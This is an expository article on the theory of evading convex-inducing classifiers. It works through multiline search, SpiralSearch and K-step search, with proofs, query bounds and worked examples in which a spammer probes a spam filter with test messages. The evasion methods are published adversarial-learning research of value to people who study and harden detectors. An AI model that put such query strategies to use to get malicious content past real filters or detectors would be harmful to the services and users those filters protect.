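# Multiline search and the query cost of evading classifiers with a convex region

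## What is the attacker looking for, and what may it ask?

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. Spam filters, intrusion detectors and fraud detectors often use only two, flagging an input as malicious or accepting it as normal. In near-optimal evasion, an attacker tries to get a malicious input past such a classifier while changing the input as little as possible. The attacker can learn about the classifier only by submitting inputs and seeing which ones it flags. The number of submissions the attacker needs is the query complexity of the problem.

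Most proven results on near-optimal evasion concern classifiers with a convex region, which roughly means that either the flagged inputs or the accepted ones form a single body without dents or holes. The query complexity depends heavily on which region is convex and on how the attacker measures changes to the input. Multiline search applies when the flagged region is convex. It runs binary searches along many lines that all start at the attacker's preferred input.

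*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) posed the problem and gave the first algorithms for linear classifiers, which separate the two classes with a flat boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers with a convex region. A longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), covered more ways of measuring change. The journal version has the same title (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012).

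### The spammer's test account

Suppose a spammer has written the message that sells its product best, and a public webmail service blocks it. The spammer opens an account on the service, sends altered versions of the message there and sees which ones reach the inbox. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues describe this dummy account in *Classifier Evasion*. They point out that an intruder can do much the same with an exploit, by padding it with instructions that do nothing or by swapping one system call for an equivalent one.

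Each test message is a membership query, meaning that the attacker submits one point and learns only its label. The filter returns no score, so the attacker cannot tell a message that the filter barely flagged from one that is far from acceptable.

The theory treats the damage a spammer does to a message by altering it separately from the burden of making queries. An altered message sells less well, and "cost" means this loss from here on. Queries use up resources and, as Nelson and colleagues note, arouse suspicion as they mount up (spammers respond by opening several accounts or by slowing down their probes). The attacker tries to keep the cost of the final message low, and the theorems are about how many queries this takes.

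Each instance, such as an email, is a point in D-dimensional space whose coordinates are its D numerical features. One feature of an email might be how often a certain word occurs in it. The classifier f splits this space in two. The flagged region X⁺, or positive class, is the set of points that f labels "+", and the accepted region X⁻, or negative class, is the set of points that f labels "−". The target instance xᴬ is the flagged instance that the attacker would most like to use, such as the spammer's original sales message.

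Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the feature space and may query any point in it, including points that correspond to no email anyone could write. It starts with one accepted instance, x⁻, which for the spammer could be any ordinary letter that gets through. It also knows the classifier's family, for instance that the flagged region is convex, but not which member of the family it faces. The classifier is deterministic and does not retrain on the queries, so a point gets the same label every time and the attacker can safely combine answers from early and late queries.

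Real detectors can break every one of these assumptions. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the assumptions as a way to study a worst-case attacker. They ignore stealth for the same reason. In their setting, the target instance is also the attacker's known flagged point, whereas Lowd and Meek gave the attacker a separate one. Using one point for both simplifies the search but makes the attacker's intentions much easier to guess, because the queries centre on the message it hopes to send.

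### Measuring cost

The cost A(x) of an instance x is its distance from the target instance. Nelson and colleagues work with weighted Lp costs:

A(x) = ( Σ_d c_d · |x_d − x_dᴬ|^p )^(1/p)

The sum runs over the D features, |x_d − x_dᴬ| is how much feature d has changed, and the weight c_d measures how much the attacker minds changing that feature. The exponent p determines how changes to different features combine. If an instance differs from the target by 3 in one feature and by 4 in another, and all weights equal 1, its L1 cost is 3 + 4 = 7. Its L2 cost is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5, and its L∞ cost is the largest single change, 4.

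L1 cost suits the spammer well, because it behaves like a count of edits. A word that the message can easily spare gets a small weight, and the web address that the reader is supposed to click gets a large one. A weight of zero would mean that the attacker does not care about a feature at all, and an infinite weight that the feature must stay exactly as it is. (There is a small trap in the notation: Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, his doctoral thesis, raises the weights to the power p as well. For p = 1 the two formulas agree.)

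The cost ball of size C is the set of all points whose cost is at most C. Under L2 cost with equal weights, it is an ordinary ball centred on the target instance. Under L1 cost, it is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.

### Minimal adversarial cost, and near enough to it

The spammer wants the lowest-cost accepted message, but one may not exist. If the boundary between the regions belongs to the flagged side, accepted instances can get ever closer to the boundary without any one of them being the closest. The theory therefore uses the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), which is the greatest lower bound on the cost of accepted instances. Geometrically, the MAC is the size at which a cost ball growing around the target instance first touches the accepted region.

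The attacker's only task is to find an ε-IMAC (ε-approximate instance of minimal adversarial cost) with few queries. An ε-IMAC is an accepted instance whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times the MAC. If the MAC is 10 and ε is 0.1, any accepted message with a cost of 11 or less qualifies.

Nelson and colleagues assume that the target instance lies in the interior of the flagged region, because if it were on the boundary, no ε-IMAC would exist, however large ε is. Accepted points would then be arbitrarily close to the target, so the MAC would be zero. An ε-IMAC would need a cost of at most (1 + ε) · 0 = 0, but the only point with cost zero is the target itself, which the classifier flags.

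### Binary search on cost

Suppose the attacker knows bounds C⁺ ≤ MAC ≤ C⁻. The upper bound C⁻ is the cost of an accepted instance that the attacker already has, initially x⁻. The lower bound C⁺ is a cost for which the attacker knows that every instance with cost up to C⁺ is flagged. (The signs follow the labels, so the smaller number carries the plus.) If C⁻/C⁺ is at most 1 + ε, the attacker can stop, because its accepted instance has cost C⁻ ≤ (1 + ε) · C⁺ ≤ (1 + ε) · MAC.

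While the ratio is still too large, the attacker tests the geometric mean of the two costs, C = √(C⁺ · C⁻), by asking whether the ball of that size contains an accepted instance. If it does, C becomes the new C⁻, and otherwise it becomes the new C⁺. The attacker uses the geometric mean because the goal concerns a ratio, and either answer reduces that ratio to its square root.

Here is a full run with C⁺ = 1, C⁻ = 16 and ε = 0.1, assuming the MAC is 6, which the attacker does not know.

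1. The attacker tests 4 and finds nothing accepted, so C⁺ = 4 and the ratio falls from 16 to 4.
2. It tests 8 and finds an accepted instance, so C⁻ = 8 and the ratio is 2.
3. It tests 5.66 and finds nothing accepted. The ratio is 1.41.
4. It tests 6.73 and finds an accepted instance. The ratio is 1.19.
5. It tests 6.17 and finds an accepted instance. The ratio is 1.09, below 1.1, and the search ends.

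The number of steps does not depend on where the MAC happens to lie. After t steps the ratio is the starting ratio raised to the power 1/2ᵗ. Setting this to be at most 1 + ε and taking logarithms twice gives the number of binary-search steps:

L = ⌈ log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ) ⌉

C⁻ and C⁺ are the starting bounds, and the outer brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For the run above, log₂ 16 is 4 and log₂ 1.1 is about 0.1375. Their quotient is about 29.1. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 4.86, so L = 5. For a starting ratio of 1,024 and ε = 0.01, the quotient is 10/0.01436, or about 697. Its base-2 logarithm is about 9.44, so L = 10.

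L grows very slowly, as a few more values make plain:

| Starting ratio C⁻/C⁺ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| 1,024 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 1,048,576 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Squaring the starting ratio, as between the last two rows, adds one step, and making ε ten times smaller adds three or four. An attacker with a very vague idea of the MAC is therefore hardly worse off than one with a good idea of it, provided the lower bound on the MAC is above zero.

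Both logarithms in the formula matter. The quotient inside the outer logarithm, 29.1 in the first example, is the number of times the attacker would have to raise the cost by 10 per cent to get from C⁺ to C⁻. An attacker that moved outwards in this way would need up to 30 tests where binary search needs 5, and up to 697 where binary search needs 10. Testing the geometric mean of the bounds also saves steps. With bounds of 1 and 1,024, ε = 0.01 and a MAC barely above 1, a search that tested the ordinary midpoint each time would take 17 steps, most of them spent bringing the upper bound down from values such as 512 and 256.

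An attacker could instead aim for additive accuracy, which means finding an accepted instance whose cost exceeds the MAC by at most a fixed amount η. The search should then test the ordinary midpoint at each step, and it takes ⌈log₂((C⁻ − C⁺)/η)⌉ steps. Unlike a ratio, η has the units of cost, so whether a given value is strict or lax depends on those units.

### What convexity adds

L counts steps, and each step usually takes far more than one query. In each step the attacker needs to know whether a cost ball contains any accepted instances, but a membership query gives the label of only one point. A single accepted point in the ball proves that the MAC is no larger than the ball's radius. However many points are flagged, there could still be a small accepted region between them, so against an arbitrary classifier no finite number of queries can raise C⁺.

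Knowing that one region is convex closes this gap. A set is convex if, for any two points in it, the straight segment between them also lies in it. If the attacker knows that the flagged region is convex and finds two flagged points, it can conclude without another query that every point on the segment between them is flagged. With more flagged points, it can conclude the same about the whole solid that has those points as its corners. If the accepted region is the convex one, the same reasoning applies to accepted points.

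A convex-inducing classifier is a two-class classifier whose flagged region or accepted region is convex. For example, a filter that stores one known malicious file and flags everything within a fixed distance of it has a convex flagged region, which is a ball around that file. An anomaly detector that draws a sphere around normal network traffic and flags everything outside it has a convex accepted region, and its attacker starts outside the sphere and wants to get in. The linear classifiers that Lowd and Meek studied also belong to this family, because a linear classifier's boundary is flat and both of its regions are convex.

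Now suppose the first filter stores two malicious files that lie far apart and flags a ball around each. This classifier is not convex-inducing. The flagged region is not convex, because both centres are flagged but the midpoint between them is accepted. The accepted region is not convex either, because a segment between accepted points on opposite sides of a ball can pass through flagged points. Storing two files is not an unusual design, and how many real detectors have a convex flagged or accepted region is a separate question.

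### Lowd and Meek's question, and a standard for "few"

Earlier work on adversaries and classifiers had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic and asked whether an attacker could, by experiment alone, find an accepted instance of minimal cost, or one within a constant factor of minimal, using a reasonable number of membership queries. They called this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. "Reasonable" meant polynomial in the number of features, the length of the classifier's description and the length of the descriptions of the instances the attacker starts with.

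They also tested it on spam filters. They trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients, then simulated an attacker who adds or disguises words at a cost of one unit per word. With a list of 23,000 English words, the attacker needed a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With only 1,000 randomly chosen words, the median against maximum entropy fell to 9,000. For every combination of filter and word list, the attacker's median final message cost at most 17 per cent more than the cheapest possible one, and no message cost more than 50 per cent extra.

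These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that made a difference, which were 16.3 per cent of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent for maximum entropy. The features also recorded only whether each word was present, and the theory of convex regions does not apply to yes-or-no features. Still, the experiment shows that a polynomial number of queries can mean a quarter of a million test emails. Lowd and Meek stress that they designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse, and that an attacker with some knowledge of the domain could use far fewer queries.

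For classifiers with a convex region, Nelson and colleagues changed the yardstick. Many of these classifiers have no natural description length, so that quantity had to go. The name had to go as well, because their algorithms find an ε-IMAC without reverse engineering the boundary. In their terms, a family of classifiers is ε-IMAC searchable under a family of costs if an algorithm finds an ε-IMAC, for every classifier and every cost in those families, with a number of queries that is polynomial in D and L. They call such an algorithm efficient. (Their wording puts "for all" before "there is an algorithm". Taken literally, this would allow a different algorithm for each classifier, with the answer already built in, and every family would pass. The sensible reading is one algorithm for the whole family.)

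The standard is strict because L is so small. A method whose query count grows in proportion to 1/ε fails it, since 1/ε grows roughly like 2 to the power L. The outward walk in steps of 10 per cent fails for the same reason. With dimension D = 100 and L = 10, a method that uses D² · L queries needs 100,000 of them and counts as efficient, while one that uses 2^D needs more than 10³⁰.

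## How does multiline search work when the flagged region is convex?

In each step of the binary search on cost, the attacker has to find out whether a cost ball contains an accepted instance. If the flagged region is convex and the attacker uses L1 cost, it only needs to query the corners of the ball. An L1 ball has 2D corners, so a step against a detector with 100 features takes at most 200 queries. Much depends on the choice of L1 here, since an L2 ball has no corners and an L∞ ball has 2^D of them. (A figure caption in the preprint by Nelson and colleagues gives the L1 ball 2^D corners as well, a misprint that Nelson corrects in his thesis.)

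### Why the corners are enough

A corner of the L1 ball of size C is a point that differs from the target instance in exactly one feature and spends the whole cost C on that feature. Changing feature d by one unit costs c_d, so a cost of C pays for a change of C/c_d, either up or down. The corners are therefore the points

xᴬ + (C/c_d) · δ_d and xᴬ − (C/c_d) · δ_d, for d = 1, …, D,

where δ_d is the vector with a 1 in place d and zeros everywhere else. Suppose a spammer gives one feature, the count of some filler word, a weight of 1 and another feature, which describes the web address, a weight of 4. In the ball of size 8, the corners for the filler word are changes of 8 up or down, and the corners for the address are changes of 2 up or down.

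By the vertex lemma, a convex flagged region that contains all 2D corners of the ball of size C contains the whole ball, so C is a lower bound on the MAC. Nelson and colleagues prove the lemma by contradiction, but a direct proof is just as short and makes clear where it uses L1 cost.

Take any point x whose cost is exactly C, and write Δ_d for the change x_d − x_dᴬ in feature d. Feature d accounts for a share α_d = c_d · |Δ_d| / C of the total cost. None of these shares is negative, and they add up to 1 because L1 cost is a plain sum over the features. For each feature that has changed, let v_d be the corner on the same side as the change, which is xᴬ + sign(Δ_d) · (C/c_d) · δ_d. Now average these corners, using the shares as weights:

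Σ α_d · v_d = xᴬ + Σ (c_d · |Δ_d| / C) · sign(Δ_d) · (C/c_d) · δ_d = xᴬ + Σ Δ_d · δ_d = x

The weights c_d and the cost C cancel, and the average is x itself. For instance, with both weights equal to 1 and the target at (0, 0), the point (1, −3) has a cost of 4. A quarter of that cost comes from the first feature and three quarters from the second, so the average is ¼ · (4, 0) + ¾ · (0, −4) = (1, −3).

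By definition, a convex region contains every weighted average of any two of its points. It also contains weighted averages of more points, because one can average two of them, then average the result with a third, and so on, without leaving the region. So if the classifier flags all the corners, it flags x. Any point that costs less than C lies on a segment from the target instance to a point that costs exactly C. The classifier flags both ends of that segment, so it also flags the point.

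If the classifier accepts even one corner, C is an upper bound on the MAC, because the attacker has found an accepted instance of cost C. This step does not require convexity. Together with the case where the classifier flags every corner, it means that any set of answers at the corners gives a new bound.

By the vertex lemma, if the classifier accepts any instance of cost C, it also accepts some corner of cost C, so the spammer gains nothing by combining changes to several features. To find the MAC, one could follow each of the 2D rays that run from the target along a single feature, note the cost at which each ray leaves the flagged region, and take the smallest. Lowd and Meek had already found that changing one feature is enough for linear classifiers with continuous features, where the best feature to change is the one with the largest classifier weight relative to the cost of changing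 it. The lemma extends this result to classifiers without such weights.

It also means that the attack ends with a peculiar message, such as an email that repeats one harmless word forty times. If all harmless words have equal weight, this email has the same L1 cost as one with forty different harmless words added. Using L1 cost means assuming that the two would sell equally well, though that depends on the spammer's readers.

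### The algorithm

Nelson and colleagues split the method into two routines. The outer routine builds W, the set of search directions, from two vectors for each feature d, δ_d/c_d and −δ_d/c_d. Adding either vector to the target xᴬ has a cost of 1, so the point at cost C along a direction e is xᴬ + C · e. The outer routine also sets C⁻ to the cost of x⁻, the accepted instance the attacker starts with.

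The inner routine is multiline search proper:

1. Record x⁻ as the best accepted instance so far.
2. If C⁻/C⁺ is at most 1 + ε, return the best accepted instance and stop. Otherwise set C = √(C⁺ · C⁻).
3. Go through the directions in W one at a time, querying the point xᴬ + C · e for each.
4. If the classifier accepts one of these points, record it as the best accepted instance. Remove from W every direction that the classifier has flagged at this cost, set C⁻ = C and return to line 2 without querying the remaining directions.
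5. If the classifier flags the point in every direction, set C⁺ = C and return to line 2.

The method runs binary searches along many rays at once, testing the same cost on every ray in each round. It ends after L rounds and returns an ε-IMAC.

Nelson and colleagues point out that the routine also relies on two properties of the cost function. First, cost must rise steadily along each ray, which it does because every ray starts at the target instance, where the cost is zero. If the rays started at another flagged point, as they might in the setting of Lowd and Meek, the cost could fall along a ray before it rose, and a binary search on cost would no longer make sense. Second, doubling a change must double its cost, so that the attacker can reach cost C by multiplying a unit-cost vector by C.

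The inner routine works with any set of directions W, including ones that change several features at once, as long as flagged answers along the directions in W give a lower bound on the MAC. For L1 cost, the 2D single-feature directions are enough, but other costs can require far more.

### Stopping at the first accepted point

As soon as the classifier accepts a point at cost C, the attacker stops querying at that cost. Nelson and colleagues call this lazy querying. One accepted instance already proves that the MAC is at most C, and no further answer at the same cost could improve on that. (Their 2010 papers and the thesis say that the accepted instance establishes a "lower bound", which must be a slip for "upper bound".)

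By stopping, the attacker gives up the chance that other directions queried at cost C might come back flagged, which would let it remove them from W. The argument for stopping considers the worst case, a malicious classifier that chooses each answer to prolong the search, subject only to the answers fitting some convex flagged region. Once this classifier has accepted one point at cost C, flagging another at the same cost would let the attacker remove a direction. It would therefore accept every further point at that cost, and the attacker's extra queries would be wasted. Nelson adds that these queries would also undo the better worst-case query count of the K-step variant of the search.

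A real spam filter's boundary is fixed, not chosen in response to the attacker's queries. Against such a filter, lazy querying can add more queries than it saves.

### Why the attacker can drop flagged directions

If the classifier flags the point at cost C along direction e but accepts the point at cost C along another direction, the attacker can permanently drop e without worsening the result of the search.

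The classifier flags both the target instance xᴬ and the point xᴬ + C · e. Because the flagged region is convex, it contains the whole segment between them, which is every point xᴬ + c · e with 0 ≤ c ≤ C. The accepted point has lowered the upper bound C⁻ to C, and all later tests use costs below C⁻, which can only fall. Any later query along e would therefore land on that segment, where the attacker already knows the classifier would flag it.

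The lower bounds that the attacker sets later must also be valid, even though it then queries only the directions left in W. Suppose that at some cost C′ < C the classifier flags the point in every remaining direction. By the argument just given, it also flags the points at cost C′ in the dropped directions. All 2D corners of the ball of size C′ are therefore flagged, so C′ is a lower bound on the MAC by the vertex lemma.

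The attacker can never run out of directions, because it drops directions only after finding an accepted point, and the direction that led to that point stays in W.

### A run in two dimensions

Let the target instance be (0, 0), with a weight of 1 on both features. The classifier flags every point (x₁, x₂) in the four-sided convex region where −10 < x₁ < 3, x₂ > −8 and x₁ + x₂ < 4.5. The attacker knows that the flagged region is convex but not where its sides are. It starts with C⁺ = 1, ε = 0.1 and the accepted instance (8, 8), which has a cost of 16.

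The attacker goes through the four search directions in the order −e₁, −e₂, +e₂, +e₁, where e₁ and e₂ are unit steps in the first and second features.

| Cost tested | Answers | C⁺ and C⁻ afterwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −e₁, −e₂ and +e₂ flagged; +e₁ accepted | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 | +e₁ flagged | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 2.83 | +e₁ flagged | 2.83 and 4 | 1.41 |
| 3.36 | +e₁ accepted | 2.83 and 3.36 | 1.19 |
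| 3.08 | +e₁ accepted | 2.83 and 3.08 | 1.09 |

At cost 4 the attacker queries (−4, 0), (0, −4) and (0, 4), and the classifier flags all three. The point (0, 4) is just inside the flagged region, because its coordinates add up to 4 and the limit is 4.5. The classifier then accepts (4, 0), so the attacker drops the other three directions. After that, the attacker needs only one query per step and finishes at (3.08, 0) after 8 queries.

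The rays in the four directions leave the flagged region at costs of 10, 8, 4.5 and 3. The MAC is the smallest of these, 3, so the attacker's instance costs about 3 per cent more than the minimum. The attacker can be sure only that the excess is at most 9 per cent, because its best lower bound is 2.83.

With neither shortcut, the attacker would have queried four corners in each of five steps, for a total of 20 queries. The order of the directions also matters. If the attacker had begun with +e₁, it would have found the accepted point (4, 0) with its first query and stopped there, leaving all four directions in W. The tests at costs 2 and 2.83 would then have taken four queries each, for a total of 11. If the attacker had kept querying at cost 4 after finding that point, it could have dropped the other three directions and brought the total back to 8. Lazy querying can therefore take more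 queries against an ordinary classifier, and the attacker can't know in advance which order is best.

The 8 queries here are one fewer than the published minimum. Nelson and colleagues state that the search takes at least |W| + L queries, where |W| is the number of directions, which gives 4 + 5 = 9. The correct minimum is |W| + L − 1, provided that the search raises the lower bound at least once. To raise it, every direction must have come back flagged, either in that step or in an earlier step that dropped the direction. This accounts for |W| queries, and each of the other L − 1 steps adds at least one more. If the search never raises the lower bound, it can finish in as few as L queries, because the first direction might be accepted in every step.

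### Starting without a lower bound

So far the attacker has started with a lower bound above zero and an accepted instance. A real attacker may well lack the lower bound. Nelson and colleagues remark in their paper on open problems that lower bounds on the MAC are typically harder to obtain than upper bounds. The reason follows from the vertex lemma. A single accepted point gives an upper bound, but a lower bound requires all 2D corners of a ball to be flagged.

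SpiralSearch supplies the missing bound. It tests the costs C⁻/2, C⁻/4, C⁻/16, C⁻/256 and so on, squaring the divisor each time. At each cost, it queries a point in one direction after another. If the classifier flags the point, that direction is consistent with the current cost being a lower bound, and the attacker adds it to a list. If the classifier accepts the point, the cost is too high to be a lower bound. The attacker then discards the directions on the list, keeps the accepted one and moves on to the next cost. SpiralSearch ends when every remaining direction is on the list.

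SpiralSearch can safely discard the listed directions because, as before, they were flagged at a cost where another direction was accepted. Discarding them also keeps the number of queries low. A flagged direction either stays on the list until the end or leaves the search, so each of the 2D directions is flagged exactly once. Each accepted answer moves the search to the next cost. With T accepted answers, SpiralSearch takes 2D + T queries.

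T is small in practice. If the attacker's accepted instance costs a million times the MAC, the divisors 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 all give costs that are too high, and the next one, about 4.3 billion, gives a valid lower bound. With 100 features, that comes to 205 queries. The lower bound is thousands of times smaller than it need be, but this adds little to the binary search that follows. The last accepted cost and the new lower bound differ by a factor of 65,536, and with ε = 0.1 the attacker closes that gap in 7 steps. Nelson and colleagues give SpiralSearch's query count as on the order of L + D, which agrees with this tally.

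In the two-dimensional example, the attacker would test cost 8 first. The classifier flags (−8, 0) but accepts (0, −8), which lies exactly on the boundary, so −e₁ drops out. At cost 4, the classifier flags −e₂ and +e₂ and accepts +e₁, which leaves only +e₁. It then flags the last query, at cost 1. SpiralSearch has used 6 queries, four flagged and two accepted, to find a lower bound of 1. Multiline search then needs another 4, for a total of 10, which is 2 more than if the attacker had known the lower bound.

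That total assumes a small improvement on the procedure as printed. SpiralSearch returns the original upper bound, 16 in the example, even though it has already found an accepted instance at cost 4. The binary search would then start by testing the geometric mean of 1 and 16, which is 4 again. Because of how SpiralSearch spaces its costs, this repetition occurs whenever it has found at least one accepted instance. The attacker can avoid it by giving the binary search the last accepted cost and the instance that achieved it.

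If the MAC is zero, SpiralSearch never ends. The attacker cannot tell a MAC of zero from a very small one, however many accepted answers it gets, so in practice it has to give up at some point.

An attacker with sample data might shorten the search by training its own classifier and using that classifier's MAC as a provisional lower bound. Nelson and colleagues suggest this but leave open how far apart the two MACs could be. The vertex lemma lets the attacker check any proposed lower bound by querying the 2D corners of the ball of that size.

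### Starting without an accepted example

An attacker that has a lower bound but no accepted instance can run the same idea outwards. It tests the costs 2C⁺, 4C⁺, 16C⁺, 256C⁺ and so on, querying every direction at each cost until the classifier accepts a point. As long as all the answers are flagged, each cost becomes the new lower bound. If the classifier accepts anything at all, this search must succeed in the end. An accepted instance of some cost R implies an accepted corner of cost R, and along the ray to that corner every point further out is accepted too. (If one of them were flagged, convexity would make the corner flagged.)

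The exponent doubles with each round, so few rounds are needed. Let T be the base-2 logarithm of log₂(MAC/C⁺), rounded up. If the MAC is more than twice the lower bound C⁺, the search finds an accepted point when it reaches the cost 2^(2^T) · C⁺, unless that cost equals the MAC exactly. Nelson and colleagues give a bound of |W| · T queries, but this omits one round, because testing the exponents 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^T takes T + 1 rounds.

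In the example, C⁺ is 1 and the MAC is 3, so T = 1. The attacker has to test costs of both 2 and 4. The classifier flags all four directions at cost 2 and the first three at cost 4, then accepts +e₁. That makes 8 queries, but |W| · T is only 4. With bounds of 2 and 4 and one direction left, the attacker finishes in 3 more queries, at costs 2.83, 3.36 and 3.08, for a total of 11.

An attacker with neither a lower bound nor an accepted example begins by querying the corners of the ball of size 1. If the classifier flags them all, 1 is a lower bound and the attacker searches outwards. If it accepts one of them, 1 is an upper bound and the attacker runs SpiralSearch. In the example, this first round takes 4 queries, which brings the total to 15. Any positive cost would work as the starting point in place of 1.

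### Features that may not change

A spammer may need the message to link to one particular web address, which gives that feature an infinite weight. The attacker leaves the two directions of any such feature out of W.

The vertex lemma still holds when some features are fixed. Instances that keep those features at their original values form a flat slice through the space, and the part of a convex region inside such a slice is also convex. The attacker searches in fewer dimensions and needs fewer queries, since each fixed feature removes two search directions.

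However, the accepted example may not give an upper bound under the new cost function. The spammer's ordinary letter that gets through the filter probably does not contain the web address, so its cost is infinite. The spammer then has to search outwards from a lower bound, like an attacker without an accepted example. If the filter flags every message that contains the address, the MAC is infinite and the search never ends.

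### Features that are free to change

A spammer might give zero weight to text in a part of the message that no reader sees. Zero-weight features often make evasion easier, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be near-optimal.

When c_d = 0, feature d can change by any amount at no cost, so the corners at C/c_d no longer exist and every cost ball extends infinitely in that direction. From finitely many flagged points, the attacker can infer only that their convex hull is flagged, and this hull is bounded, so it cannot contain a cost ball.

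No other method can fix this. Suppose an attacker has made finitely many queries, and every zero-cost point it queried was flagged. The answers are consistent with a classifier that flags little more than the convex hull of the flagged points and accepts everything else. Against that classifier, a large enough change to a free feature evades detection at no cost. The MAC is then zero, and the only ε-IMACs are accepted instances with zero cost. The attacker can therefore never be sure that an accepted instance with positive cost is near-optimal.

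Nelson and colleagues say the difficulty is that an accepted zero-cost instance could be arbitrarily far away in any direction among the free features. When the flagged region is convex, only the distance is a real obstacle, because the vertex lemma also applies to the free features taken by themselves. If an accepted zero-cost instance exists, there is one that changes a single free feature, and the attacker can find it by pushing each free feature up and down by amounts that grow doubly exponentially. If none exists, the attacker cannot confirm this from any number of flagged answers.

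As a practical compromise, Nelson and colleagues propose giving the free features a small weight that shrinks with each run. The attacker repeats multiline search for a fixed number of runs, using a weight of 2^(−t) in run t, and stops early if it finds an accepted instance that changes only free features. In the two-dimensional example with x₂ free, one run is enough. At a weight of ½, the ray along +e₂ leaves the flagged region at a cost of 2.25, compared with 3 for the ray along +e₁. Multiline search returns a point with x₁ = 0 and x₂ between 4.5 and 4.95, and its true cost is zero.

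The same attacker would do badly if changes to x₂ alone evaded the classifier only beyond 1,000,000 in either direction. Until the weight on x₂ fell below about 3 in a million, the search would keep returning a point near (3, 0), because that point would appear to have a lower cost. This would happen in the first 18 runs, and the search would return a zero-cost change to x₂ only in the 19th. An attacker that had decided to stop after ten runs would end up with a cost of about 3 when zero was possible.

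## How many queries are needed when the flagged region is convex?

Plain multiline search under L1 cost takes L steps of at most 2D queries each, so it needs at most 2D · L queries. For a detector with D = 100 features and L = 10, that is 2,000 queries. Searching the directions in random order lowers this to at most about 259 queries on average. Nelson and colleagues prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than max{D, L} queries, or 100 in this example.

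### Round regions and lopsided ones

Plain search reaches its limit of 2,000 queries against an ordinary classifier. Suppose the classifier flags exactly the points that cost less than C⁻, so all 200 rays leave the flagged region at the same cost. Every test is then at a cost below C⁻, and the classifier flags the query in every direction. The attacker drops directions only after a query is accepted, which never happens, so it makes 200 queries in each of the ten steps.

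Suppose the bounds are 1 and 1,024 and one ray leaves the flagged region at a cost of 3, while the other 199 stay inside it beyond 1,000. If the attacker queries the short ray last, the first step takes 200 queries and drops the other 199. The nine remaining steps take one query each, for a total of 209.

The attacker could instead search one direction at a time. It runs a complete binary search along the first ray, then checks every other ray once at the lower bound this gives. On the round region this takes 10 + 199 = 209 queries. But each time the classifier accepts the point checked, the attacker must run a new binary search along that shorter ray. If every ray is shorter than the one before it, the total is again about 2,000.

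Nelson and colleagues say that testing all directions at once works best on elongated regions and testing one at a time works best on round ones. That is a fair rule of thumb, but the order of the directions also affects the number of queries. The lopsided region above needs few queries under either strategy because it has only one short ray, which causes at most one new search.

### K-step multiline search

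To avoid the worst of both strategies, Nelson and colleagues combine them. Their K-step multiline search works in phases, and each phase begins with K steps of binary search along a single direction:

1. Choose a direction e from W. Starting from the current bounds C⁺ and C⁻, run K steps of binary search along e alone. Call the resulting bounds for this one ray B⁺ (flagged) and B⁻ (accepted).
2. Query the other directions in W at cost B⁺, one after another.
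3. If the classifier flags them all, B⁺ is a lower bound on the MAC by the vertex lemma. Set C⁺ = B⁺ and C⁻ = B⁻.
4. If the classifier accepts one of them, stop querying and set C⁻ = B⁺. Drop every direction that the classifier has flagged at this cost, which always includes e.

The attacker repeats this until C⁻/C⁺ is at most 1 + ε. With K = 1 the method is essentially plain search, and with K = L it searches one direction at a time.

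In the earlier two-dimensional example, the rays −e₁, −e₂, +e₂ and +e₁ leave the flagged region at costs of 10, 8, 4.5 and 3. The starting bounds are 1 and 16, ε is 0.1 and L is 5, so K is 3. Along −e₁, the attacker tests 4, 8 and 11.3 and learns that B⁺ = 8. It then queries −e₂ at cost 8, and the classifier accepts. The attacker has used four queries to drop one direction and halve the upper bound. The next two phases go the same way, and the search ends after 16 queries, twice as many as plain search took. (It takes 18 if the attacker always completes its K steps, as the printed procedure requires.) The count is high because the attacker tries the rays in order from longest to shortest. If it starts with +e₁ and stops as soon as its bounds are close enough, it needs only 8 queries.

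### Proving the bound

K-step multiline search takes at most L + (⌈L/K⌉ + K + 1) · |W| queries, where |W| is the number of directions at the start. Nelson and colleagues prove this by returning to the malicious classifier. In each phase, it can either flag all the other directions at cost B⁺ (a confirming phase) or accept one of them (a dropping phase).

A confirming phase brings the attacker closer to its target ratio. Each step of binary search halves the logarithm of C⁻/C⁺, and the search is over after L halvings. Since a confirming phase contributes K halvings and no phase ever widens the gap, there can be at most ⌈L/K⌉ confirming phases. Each one takes K queries along e and at most |W| − 1 along the other directions. Rounding L/K up adds less than 1 to it, so together these phases take at most

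⌈L/K⌉ · (K + |W| − 1) ≤ L + K + ⌈L/K⌉ · (|W| − 1) queries.

A dropping phase may hardly reduce the ratio at all. The malicious classifier can flag all K points along e, which pushes B⁺ up close to C⁻, and then accept another direction at B⁺. The upper bound falls only from C⁻ to B⁺. But the attacker now drops at least one direction. If it drops E directions in this phase, it has used K queries along e, E − 1 queries that came back flagged and one that the classifier accepted, which makes K + E. At least one direction always survives, so the attacker can drop at most |W| − 1 directions in the whole search, and there can be at most |W| − 1 dropping phases. Together they take at most

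(|W| − 1) · K + (|W| − 1) = (|W| − 1) · (K + 1) queries.

The two totals add up to L + (⌈L/K⌉ + K + 1) · |W| − ⌈L/K⌉ − 1, which is slightly less than the bound.

Without lazy querying, the attacker could make |W| − 1 queries in a dropping phase, on top of the K along e, and still drop only e. In the proof, the total for the dropping phases would then grow with the square of |W|.

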